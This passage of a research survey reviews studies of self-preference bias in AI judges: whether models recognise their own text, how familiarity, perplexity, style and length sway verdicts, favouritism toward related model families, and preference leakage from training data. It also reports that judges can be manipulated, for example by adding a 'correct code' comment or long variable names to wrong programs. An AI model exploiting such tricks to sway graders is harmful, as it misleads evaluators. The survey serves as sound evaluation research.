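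Davidson and colleagues found that no model recognised its own answers consistently. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so GPT-3.5 was systematically picking Opus's answers as its own. The models' choices followed much the same pattern when they were asked which answer they preferred, and the team concluded that models pick the answer they think best. Accuracy did exceed 90% on some questions, often because a model had a telltale opening, refusal or layout.

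Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each wrote 100 short texts and 100 longer ones, and every model then judged whether it had written each text. Because nine in ten texts were by other models, always answering no would score 90%, but average accuracy was only 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. Most models rarely said yes, and those that said it more often were usually wrong when they did.

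When the models had to choose a text's author from a list of all ten models, they were right about 10–11% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. About 94% of their guesses on short texts and 97.7% on long ones named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often associated these families with high quality.

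A wrong answer on this test doesn't always mean that the model failed to recognise the text. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that saying no was better than claiming authorship without being certain. In another, it dismissed "gpt-5" as an option because it believed no such model had been released. So the test also measures a model's willingness to claim a text and its knowledge of its own name.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of the disagreement between earlier studies to differences in design. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversation, code and safety questions. Models generally recognised their own text better in pairs than in single texts, and better when the texts appeared inside the user's message than when they appeared as the model's own earlier replies. Quality affected accuracy in every format. The difference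 in Elo rating between the judge and the other writer explained 23% to 34% of the variation in each judge's accuracy.

Human-rated quality did not fully explain the judges' accuracy, though. When St. Amand and colleagues estimated accuracy on pairs for writers of equal Elo, 21 of 23 judge configurations were above chance, 17 of them clearly so. They take this as a sign that recognition does not depend on quality alone. But Elo reflects how people rate a model's answers, and a judge may rate its own answers higher than people do. If it overrates its own text for any reason and then claims whichever text it rates highest, it will appear to recognise itself. On pairs, the models' answers about authorship and quality were closely linked, so above-chance recognition could be a *result* of self-preference.

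The content of an answer can have the same effect. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five judges compare answers, each with an explanation, to multiple-choice questions about long passages. They looked at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right. Judges that identified the wrong answer as their own were also more likely to prefer it (a correlation of 0.63). Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own wording. Recognition and harmful self-preference both rose, whereas recognition should have fallen if judges relied on style. With no difference in style, the judges tended to identify the answer they agreed with as their own.

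When Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, both recognition and harmful self-preference fell. The same edits had less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so a loss of quality can't explain most of the change. But changing the words also makes a text less familiar to the judge, and the experiment doesn't show whether this or the weaker recognition reduced the preference.

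### What newer models can identify

The near-chance results of 2025 no longer hold for the strongest models, which by late 2026 could reliably tell which company's model had written a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, 2026) gave five models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers, and asked them to name the writer without a list to choose from. On texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer 99.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon about 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol only 59%.

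A judge can recognise a text's developer without recognising its own text. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same developer instead. Fable, Opus and Argon also attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, to Claude. A Claude judge that rewarded texts it attributed to Claude would therefore also reward texts by other Claude models and some competitors.

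Desai and colleagues asked directly about authorship, so their results don't show whether a judge identifies the author while grading. They do suggest one explanation for why showing judges the authors' names hardly changed their bias in Ansari and colleagues' medical study. The judges may have already recognised the texts, so the names added little information. The result could also mean that authorship had no influence on their rankings.

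### Reacting without being able to report

A model can carry information about authorship that its answers don't reveal. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, looked for such information in a small chat model and in its base model, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. They first found that the chat model had been using length as a clue. After they cut all the texts to the same length, it could still tell its own texts from human ones, but mostly not from those of other chat models. On single texts, it was right 52% to 66% of the time, depending on the collection, while the base model was at chance. Perplexity would have been a useful clue, but it correlated only weakly with the chat model's answers.

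They then examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They averaged the activations for texts the model had correctly said it wrote, and subtracted the average for texts it had correctly said it did not write. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it, is called steering. Around layer 16 of the model's 32, steering could make the model claim essentially every text or deny every text, depending on the direction. Removing the vector cut the share of texts it claimed from about 50% to under 30%. Adding the vector only to the activations for a text's words, which Ackerman and Panickssery call colouring, changed which of two texts the model said it had written.

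This is strong evidence that the vector affects claims of authorship, but what the vector represents is less clear. Cheerful, conversational texts activated it most, and unpleasant or highly technical ones activated it least, so it may represent something like "text that an assistant would write". The experiments also measured only claims of authorship, so they don't show whether the vector affects which texts the model prefers.

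In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations with their answers. When shown one text at a time and asked whether they had written it, three models of about 8 billion parameters averaged between 39% and 49% accuracy. The team then used labelled examples to find patterns in the final layer that separated a model's own texts from others, and adjusted the model's answers to match. Accuracy rose to between 66% and 88%, so the activations contained enough information to separate the texts. But the researchers supplied the labels, so the result doesn't show that the models treated the difference as one between their own writing and someone else's.

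G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, show how a model can react to its own text without having to identify it. The reaction is a drop in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next words:

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the possible words. If two words are equally likely, H is 0.69. If one has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, H is 0.33, and the model is more certain about what comes next.

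Five chat models each read replies that they and the other four had written to the same 20 prompts. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own replies. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B did not show this effect. Among chat models, the effect was nearly absent in those of about 2 billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion. In OLMo-3 32B, whose developers released versions from each stage of training, the effect first appeared after training on example conversations, and only when the text was in the assistant's part of the conversation. After training on preferences between answers, it also appeared when the text was outside that part.

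Part of the mechanism is that a model tends to assign high probability to its own text, and its activations track how surprising, or improbable, a text is. When G. and Lindsey steered those activations towards low surprise, the model's next predictions became more certain. All of this can happen without the model judging whether it wrote the text.

A separate experiment showed that reporting can depend on a different mechanism. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but sometimes began its answer for it with "Haggis is", a technique called prefilling. The model often reported correctly that someone had prefilled its answer. But when the researchers replaced its stored representation of the question with one from a request to describe haggis, it stopped reporting the prefill. This happened even when they made the replacement after the answer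 was complete, so the model must have compared the question with the answer only when reporting. Changing only the part of the representation related to surprise and entropy had no effect on the report, while changing the rest had the full effect.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found something similar in Claude Opus 4.1. The model disowned the out-of-place word "bread" when Lindsey had prefilled it, but accepted it as intended when Lindsey also added a representation of bread to the activations before that word. In both experiments, the model could refer back to activations from earlier in the same conversation. A judge that receives a finished text in a new prompt must work from the text alone.

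A judge may recognise a character in the text more than the model that produced it. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct whether it had written various one-sentence summaries, about 30 of each kind. It gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for human ones, but it gave its base model's summaries about the same probability as its own. When it had written summaries in character, it gave 0.89 for those written as a librarian and 0.05 for those written as a pirate. Its answers depended on how closely the text resembled its usual assistant voice.

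The study also provides evidence that familiarity does not fully explain why a model claims a text as its own. Llama disclaimed famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare, although it had memorised them and read them with very low entropy. Entropy still has some bearing on what a model reports. When G. steered an entropy-related direction in the activations, the model claimed nearly all the summaries at one extreme and almost none at the other. This happened with both human summaries and its own, so at those extremes the steering changed how ready the model was to claim a text, not how well it could tell its own summaries from human ones.

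### Separating recognition from familiarity

To find out whether recognition or familiarity drives self-preference, an experiment has to change one and hold the other fixed. St. Amand and colleagues came closest to this by training models to claim another model's text as their own. After GPT-OSS 20B was trained to claim text by Qwen 3.0 30B, it ranked Qwen's answers to everyday instructions 1.14 places higher than before. Qwen, trained to claim text by GPT-OSS 120B, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. The training taught each judge to answer a question about authorship, not to write like the other model, so there is little reason to think the other model's wording became much more familiar.

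This is better evidence than the original fine-tuning experiment, but it has some of the same weaknesses. The judges may have carried over a habit of choosing whatever text the training had rewarded. In the parallel experiment, where models learned to claim their own text, the effect was largest when the training format was closest to the judging task, which is what we would expect from such a habit. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own text lower after five of seven kinds of training. As in the original experiment, the results show what recognition can do after training, but they don't establish what it does in an ordinary judge.

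A more direct test would not involve training the judge. Researchers could show it two answers, ask only which is better, and add or remove Ackerman and Panickssery's vector while it reads. Gold judgments would establish which answer is better. If recognition causes self-preference, removing the vector while the judge reads its own answer should lower that answer's score, and adding it while the judge reads the rival's answer should raise the rival's score. If familiarity is the cause, neither change should affect the scores as long as the perplexity of the answers stays the same.

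Because the vector also responds to a cheerful tone, the test would need to include pairs in which the judge wrote neither answer. If the vector works through recognition, removing it should have much less effect on those pairs. Repeating the test with a random vector of the same size would show whether any disturbance to the activations has a similar effect.

The reverse test would hold recognition fixed and vary familiarity. The judge would compare pairs of equally good texts that it is equally confident it did not write, but that differ in perplexity. If it prefers the more familiar one, familiarity can produce a preference without recognition.

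## Preference for familiar wording and style

A language model uses the same probabilities to write text and to read it, so it usually finds its own text easier to predict than text by others. According to the familiarity account of self-preference, a judge rewards predictable text and so favours its own answers, whether or not it recognises them as its own.

The surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reader gave it, so a text with low average surprise has low perplexity. When judge p reads text that model q wrote by sampling from its own probabilities, the expected surprise per word is

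H(q) + D(q‖p)

where H(q) is the entropy of q's writing and D(q‖p) measures how far the judge's probabilities are from q's. D is zero when the judge reads its own text and positive when the two models differ. A rival's text can still be the more familiar one if the rival writes very uniformly. If the judge's own entropy is 0.9, and the rival has an entropy of 0.5 and a D of 0.3, the rival's text has a surprise of only 0.8. The familiarity account predicts that the judge will favour the rival here, and the recognition account does not.

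Text can be predictable without being simple. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compares machine-written texts with matched human ones. The machine texts used longer and rarer words but were 6.5% less surprising on average, because the context made those words easy to predict.

### Ratings at each level of perplexity

Wataoka and colleagues put the familiarity account forward in 2024, after measuring self-preference in eight models of 2023. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Their metric comes from research on fairness in classifiers:

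Bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the rival's answer | people preferred that)

GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other model's (42.4%). Its bias score, the difference between these two rates, was 0.52, the highest of the eight models. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B came next, and three models had slightly negative scores.

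This metric can make a strong model look biased when it is not, because people's votes contain errors. Suppose a model's answer is better in 95% of pairs and people vote wrongly 10% of the time. (Two such voters would agree on 82% of pairs, about as often as the experts on MT-Bench did.) People then vote for the rival in 14% of pairs, but the model's answer is better in about two-thirds of those. A perfectly accurate judge would get a bias score of 0.67.

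To look for a cause, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity, then compared how often the judge and the human voters picked a given answer in each group. Some preference for predictable text is reasonable, since garbled text is hard to predict, so the sign of bias is responding to perplexity more strongly than people do. Four of the six judges tested this way did, as did later Llama models, up to Llama 3.1.

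Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. For four of the six judges, answers with the same perplexity advantage won about equally often whether or not the judge had written them. All six judges assigned lower perplexity to their own answers on average. The researchers concluded that self-preference is fundamentally a preference for familiar text.

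The data do not fully support that conclusion. The team could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so the analysis leaves out the model with the largest bias. The remaining judges were weak even for their time. Errors in people's votes are a problem here too. If predictable answers really were better, random errors would weaken the relation between perplexity and people's choices, and an accurate judge would seem to respond to perplexity too strongly.

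Two other papers support the general pattern. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) subtracts human scores from a judge's scores and correlates the difference with how probable the text is. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B both overrated probable text when grading data descriptions and grammar corrections. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) found that LLM evaluators preferred low-perplexity summaries, which they called "familiarity bias".

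### Recording what the judge finds predictable

Awuni and colleagues recorded the probabilities that newer judges gave to the answers they read. No judge read its own answers, so the results measure preference for the judge's model family. After controls for quality and length, an answer from the judge's family had 35% higher odds of winning (a coefficient of 0.299 in a logistic regression). When the team also controlled for how much more predictable the answer was to the judge than the competing answer, the coefficient fell by 61%, to 0.116, or 12% higher odds.

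Awuni and colleagues point out that the 61% is not the share of the bias that familiarity causes. Something else, such as shared training data, could make an answer easier for the judge to predict and also make the judge more likely to favor it. Family and predictability are also so closely correlated here that a regression has trouble separating their effects. Although the team measured predictability on only the first 400 characters of each answer, predictability still predicted the verdicts, while a general measure of stylistic similarity between judge and answer did not (p = 0.91).

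Perplexity explains less when the two answers are in different languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between the difference in perplexity and the judge's preference, so perplexity accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more inclined to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

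Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, came close to testing familiarity without recognition. They took two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training, and had each stage write very short stories. Each stage then judged 200 pairs of stories by the *other* family. For every judge they fitted

p(x) = a + b·(difference in surprise) + c·(difference in log length)

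where p(x) is the probability that the judge picks story x as the better one. A negative b means that it prefers the more predictable story.

Only one of the seven judges, the OLMo-2 base model, had a b clearly below zero (−0.057). The stories in a pair differed in surprise by 0.40 on average, so predictability moved this judge's choices by about 2.3 percentage points. If anything, Zephyr's judges leaned slightly towards the less predictable story. Training made both families' writing more predictable but did not detectably increase their preference for predictable writing. With only ten story prompts, though, an increase of up to about 5 points on the most unequal pairs remains possible.

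These small effects are hard to reconcile with a general preference for low perplexity, at least in small judges of fiction. But Nik Khah and Bahreini could not hold quality fixed. Each pair compared stories from different stages of training, so differences in quality could have offset a preference for predictability. They tried to produce less predictable stories without changing anything else, but the methods that worked also ruined some of the stories.

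### Changing the style and keeping the content

Chen, Wang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite both answers in a pair in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous", and measured the judges' DBG scores before and after. They left DeepSeek-V3 out of the gold panel for this test. In a separate experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same collection of conversations, UltraChat, to see whether shared training data would reduce each model's bias against the other.

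| Judge | Change | DBG score before | DBG score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both answers made "attractive" | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Both answers made "attractive" | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Both answers made "humorous" | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Both answers made "humorous" | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both models trained on UltraChat | 10.5 | 2.1 |
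| Qwen2.5-7B | Both models trained on UltraChat | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Having DeepSeek rewrite the answers in a common style removed between 30% and 62% of the measured bias, so wording seems to matter a good deal. But familiarity may not account for all of that reduction, for two reasons. First, the rewriting removed most of the cues by which a judge could recognise its own answer, along with the familiar phrasing. Second, the largest drop came from Llama-3.1-8B, a base model with no chat training. A weak judge's DBG score falls when its answers come closer in quality to the rival's, and DeepSeek may have improved the weaker answers as it rewrote them. The team's check that the rewriting preserved meaning was also rough, since it relied on a plot showing that numerical representations of the old and new texts overlapped.

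The two models in the experiment with shared training data also have chat versions from their developers. These learned from different data and had DBG scores of 6.1 (Llama) and 7.6 (Qwen), so chat training alone does not explain the low scores after UltraChat. Models trained on the same conversations probably write more alike, which makes the other's answers nearly as familiar to each model as its own. They may also come to judge answers by the same standards, which would lower the scores too.

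Summaries allow a more gradual comparison. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine judge models with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters choose between a human summary and a machine one, in more than 94,000 judgments. To limit the influence of length, they kept only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked for machine summaries of about 100. They measured overlap by counting the words and phrases the two summaries shared. To get more pairs with high overlap, they also had models rephrase the human summaries while keeping the long phrases.

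Eight of the nine judges preferred the machine summary more often when it overlapped less with the human one. Judges with 8 and 12 billion parameters showed this pattern even when a 1-billion-parameter model wrote the machine summaries. When the overlap was high, the judges mostly chose by position, picking a different summary when the order was swapped.

We would expect this if judges prefer machine phrasing, because a machine summary that borrows human phrases has less of it. But a judge also has little reason to choose between two nearly identical summaries, whichever phrasing it prefers. Fang and colleagues had no human ratings of the summaries, so the machine ones may have been better. They also did not measure how predictable each judge found the summaries, so the result is evidence about wording in general more than about perplexity.

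### Superficial changes to code

Code makes it easier to separate style from quality, because one can change how a program looks without changing what it does. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested six judges on 2,000 programs that people had submitted to programming contests, half of which were correct. The judges decided whether each program worked, before and after superficial changes to its code.

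In one change, Moon and colleagues replaced the variable names with strings of 24 random letters, which made judges more likely to call a program correct in 80% of the combinations tested. On Python, the share of programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted rose from 80% to 84% for correct programs and from 36.5% to 48% for wrong ones. In a follow-up with the same judge, random one-letter names made it stricter, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and longer names had a larger effect.

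This goes against the simplest version of the familiarity account, because the judges became more favourable even though a string of random letters is about as unpredictable as text can be. Moon and colleagues did not measure perplexity, however. The judges may have taken long names for a sign of sophistication.

Adding many unused functions had a similar effect. One unused function had no consistent effect across the judges, but with eight unused functions, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 89% of the correct programs and 53% of the wrong ones. A comment reading "correct code" raised acceptance more than any other change. Asking the judge to write test cases before its verdict reduced most of the shifts but lowered accuracy on the unaltered programs from 71.6% to 66.75%.

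### Format, length and phrasing

In several of these experiments, length can influence judges independently of predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that training made their judges more responsive to a story's length and to the order of the stories, but hardly changed their response to predictability. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that self-preference was strongest for a judge's longest outputs on programming and medical tasks, perhaps because mistakes in long outputs are harder to find.

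Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared the cues that influence people and AI judges. They used 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, with votes from researchers and verdicts from four judges, and estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the others stay the same. Length had no significant effect on people, but Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B strongly preferred longer answers. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of cited sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with people and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the judges, although only the people could look up the sources. Telling the judges not to favour longer answers left at least 97% of their verdicts unchanged.

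The judges differed in which cues affected their scores. Length barely affected the scores from Skywork-Critic-70B, which was trained specifically as a judge, but it penalised a large number of citations by 12.8 points, compared with 3.5 points for people. The same producer's habits can therefore raise its scores with some judges and lower them with others.

Phrasing is the cue most closely tied to the judge's own writing. The best evidence that small word choices matter is Mahbub and Feng's experiment, in which replacing two words with synonyms reduced harmful self-preference, though formatting and length would have stayed almost the same. Awuni and colleagues' results fit this, because their measure of general similarity would not capture such details, while the judge's word probabilities would reflect them.

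### When style is part of quality

Whether a preference for style counts as bias depends first on what the judge is supposed to assess. Clear headings may make a recipe easier to follow, so a judge can reasonably reward them when scoring readability, but they cannot make a program correct. Similarly, the probability a model assigns to a sentence is a fair clue to its fluency but a poor one to whether it reports the data accurately.

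Where style does count, the natural standard is what the intended readers prefer. Soumik defines bias as "a systematic preference that human readers do not share". By that definition, he classes the markdown preferences of Gemini, Claude and Llama judges as bias, but allows that GPT-4o's may reflect a real gain in readability. The two people in his study saw the headings and bold type displayed, as a reader would. But they gave only 60 verdicts between them, so the margin of error is about 13 points. Their preferences differ clearly from those of the judge that chose markdown most often, but not clearly from those of the judge with the weakest markdown preference among the ones he calls biased.

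An average can also hide disagreement among readers. If half of them want a direct answer and half want caveats first, a judge that always rewards caveats matches the taste of many readers but still gives an advantage to every model that writes that way. GPT-4's list of blue items, for example, opens with a remark about being unable to see. That style is defensible, but a judge may reward it because it is also the judge's own.

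### What familiarity leaves unexplained

Pombal and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether self-preference persists when familiarity is equal. Their judges decided, yes or no, whether an output met each item in a rubric. For items that an output failed, the researchers measured how often a judge wrongly marked them as met, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

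For nine open-weight judges, researchers sorted all the outputs by perplexity and recalculated the self-preference ratio within each quarter, where 1 means no self-preference. In the most familiar quarter, which had the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 on programming tasks, 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on simple instructions such as "no commas". Without the sorting, the nine judges' ratios averaged 1.79, 0.99 and 1.11, respectively. Familiarity may therefore account for the mild self-preference on simple instructions. On medical conversations, the judges showed no self-preference on average even before the sorting.

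On programming, familiarity does not seem to account for all of the self-preference. The 95% interval for the ratio of 1.48 runs from 1.10 to 2.61, which excludes 1 but is too wide to show whether sorting by perplexity reduced the bias. The sorting is also coarse, so even within the most familiar quarter, a judge's own programs may be more familiar to it than the rest. The other three quarters contain too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative.

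Recognition is one possible explanation for the remaining bias. The ratio was 1.88 when a judge identified a program as its own and 0.72 when it did not. But a judge may also claim a program *because* it thinks the program is correct. A more ordinary explanation is that the judge makes the same mistake in grading that it made in writing the program, which rewording would not prevent. Chen, Wang and colleagues also suspected that the content of the answers caused the bias that remained after rewriting.

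Familiar wording probably explains a substantial part of self-preference in open-ended comparisons, as both the rewriting experiment and the recorded probabilities suggest. It explains less when a judge has to decide whether something is correct. The exact share is unknown because no experiment has yet changed predictability while holding quality, recognition and content fixed. The studies that measured perplexity directly used open-weight judges, so they do not show whether familiarity causes the bias of a commercial model such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

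## Favouring related models and machine-written text

If a judge favours text that reads like its own, it may also favour other models that write similarly. These could be models from the same developer, models trained on the judge's output, or language models in general. The usual advice for avoiding self-preference is to use a different model as the judge, but how well this works depends on how far the preference extends to other models.

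### Models from the same family

Awuni and colleagues used one judge from each of four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), and no judge evaluated its own answers. Each judge compared every pairing of the families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. If a judge chose different winners in the two orders, each answer received half a point.

Awuni and colleagues measured judges' preference for their own model family by comparing how different judges scored the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available points, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the other three gave them 42.1%, so both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points. The figure was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and the average over the four was 6.7. Comparing a judge's scores for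 its own family with its scores for the others is misleading here, because the panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest. That comparison would make the Qwen judge look biased by 16 points, since it gave the other families 46.0% on average, and the Yi judge look fair, since it gave them 50.1%.

Human verdicts did not account for the family effect. Two researchers compared 400 of the pairs without knowing who had written the answers, and agreed on 266. Adding those verdicts to a regression on the matching pairs changed the family coefficient only slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382. Controlling for predictability had a larger effect, reducing the coefficient in the full data from 0.299 to 0.116. The remaining effect was still significant (p = 0.006), so something besides familiar wording seems to contribute.

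The 6.7-point advantage is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent entries in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, where the median gap is 1.09 points. However, the advantage and the gaps measure different things. Removing the Qwen judge from the panel also lowers the advantage to 3.7 points.

Family preference also appears in newer models. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, compared with 1.22 places for a judge's own answer. The researchers note that the family average includes each judge's own answer, so on its own it cannot separate the two preferences. Together, though, the two averages allow a rough estimate. Let s be the lift that a judge gives its own answer and t the lift it gives its sibling's answer, both measured against judges from other families. One of the seven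 other judges in the first comparison is the sibling, so

s − t/7 = 1.22 and (s + t)/2 = 1.27

These give s ≈ 1.4 and t ≈ 1.2. If the averages weight all eight models equally, a judge favoured its sibling's answer nearly as much as its own.

Żatuchin cites another medical study, by Philipp and colleagues, that used physicians' verdicts as the standard. It found that judges favoured related models by 6.6 points in the GPT family and 11.5 points in the Gemma family.

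Other studies found little family preference, or the reverse. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters chose its own family's feedback 2.78 points less often than the other judges did. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judge explanations of how parts of a neural network work. The Gemini judge gave GPT-5.4's explanations a higher average quality score (0.58) than GPT-5.4 did (0.48). For task accuracy, though, each judge scored its own family 0.05 or 0.06 higher than the other judge did.

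Judges may consistently favour their own model family without changing the ranking. *Re-Search* (2026), which tests models with a questioning game about research papers, used three judges. Each rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other two judges did, but all three ranked GPT-5.4 first, and the Qwen judge ranked its own family last.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A shared developer is only a rough sign that two models are alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured likeness directly, by how often two models choose the same answers to multiple-choice questions. Their measure is called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

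κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, given the probabilities they assign to each option. The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with five options. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 1%, so the expected agreement is 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.4. The agreement beyond chance here comes largely from the models making the same mistakes.

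Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves. They gave 39 models questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test covering 14 subjects, both with and without the answer options. They used the answers with options to measure similarity, then had nine judges decide, using only their own knowledge, whether the answers written without options were correct. The correlation between similarity and the judges' scores averaged 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version).

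A judge can favour similar models without favouring a particular style, since it may accept another model's mistake because it makes the same one. The correlation between similarity and higher scores doesn't prove that similarity causes them. Testing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable. The controls also don't remove the effect of model family, so some of the correlation may reflect a preference for models from the judge's own family.

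Judges from other developers may be less independent than they seem. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar errors. If that trend has continued since early 2025, when the comparison ends, using a judge from another developer now avoids fewer shared errors than it did then.

### Models trained on a judge's output

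Models can also be related through training, even across developers. Many developers train a model on answers written by a stronger one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, examine what happens when the stronger model, or a relative of it, later acts as the judge. They distinguish three roles:

- The generator G writes the training data.
- The student learns from that data and then answers new prompts.
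- The judge J scores the student's answers.

Preference leakage occurs when the score is too high because J is related to G. Let K be another judge that is just as good at assessing quality but unrelated to G. Then there is leakage if

E[score from J] > E[score from K]

where both averages are over the same student's answers. The generator and judge may be the same model, belong to the same family, or have an inheritance relationship, in which one was built from the other or trained on its output.

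In their main experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They used each set of answers to train a copy of Mistral-7B and a copy of Qwen-2.5-14B, both base versions with no chat training. The three models that had written the answers then judged the trained models in pairs.

The preference leakage score for a pair measures how far each student's win rate with its own generator as judge exceeds the mean of its win rates under both students' generators. Each difference is divided by that student's mean, and the two results are averaged. If each student wins 60% of the time under its own generator and 40% under the other's, the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. Because the score compares two judges on the same answers, a difference in quality between the students cannot create leakage by itself, but it can magnify the score. A gap of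 10 points between the judges gives a score of 10% when the students are equally good, but about 16% when one of them wins 80% of the time on average.

Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini had an average leakage score of 23.6%, and Qwen students had 27.9%. For Llama and Gemini, the scores were 16.4% and 21.9%. But for GPT-4o and Llama they were −0.1% and 1.7%, practically no leakage. Every high score involves Gemini, so either GPT-4o and Llama favour similar outputs or much of the bias comes from the Gemini judge. The score can't show which, because it averages over both judges.

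Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between generator and judge, using Mistral students and the GPT–Gemini pair. They tested the students on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, and on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Relationship | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator is the judge | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Generator learned from the judge, same prompts reused | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
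| Generator learned from the judge, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The most striking results are for inheritance, where a Mistral model learned from the judge's answers and then wrote the training data for a second Mistral model. The second model never saw any text by the judge, but its scores were inflated almost as much as if it had. The low score for different series may be partly because the judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older and weaker, and any preference shows up less when a judge is erratic.

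The way the student learned also mattered. The score was 5.2% when the generator only chose between pairs of answers and the student learned from those choices. It was −2.7% when the student saw four of the generator's answers as examples in its prompt but was not trained on them. Students seem to pick up the judge's preferences mainly by learning to imitate full answers. When Li and colleagues mixed the generator's answers with other data, leakage grew with the share of the generator's answers, and no threshold separated safe mixtures from unsafe ones.

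The judges appear to favour these students without identifying them. When asked whether a single text came from their own student, they were right 41% to 53% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. A small classifier trained on the answers could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the text did contain clues. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For the Llama and Gemini students, the same changes lowered leakage only from 18.8% to about 14.5%.

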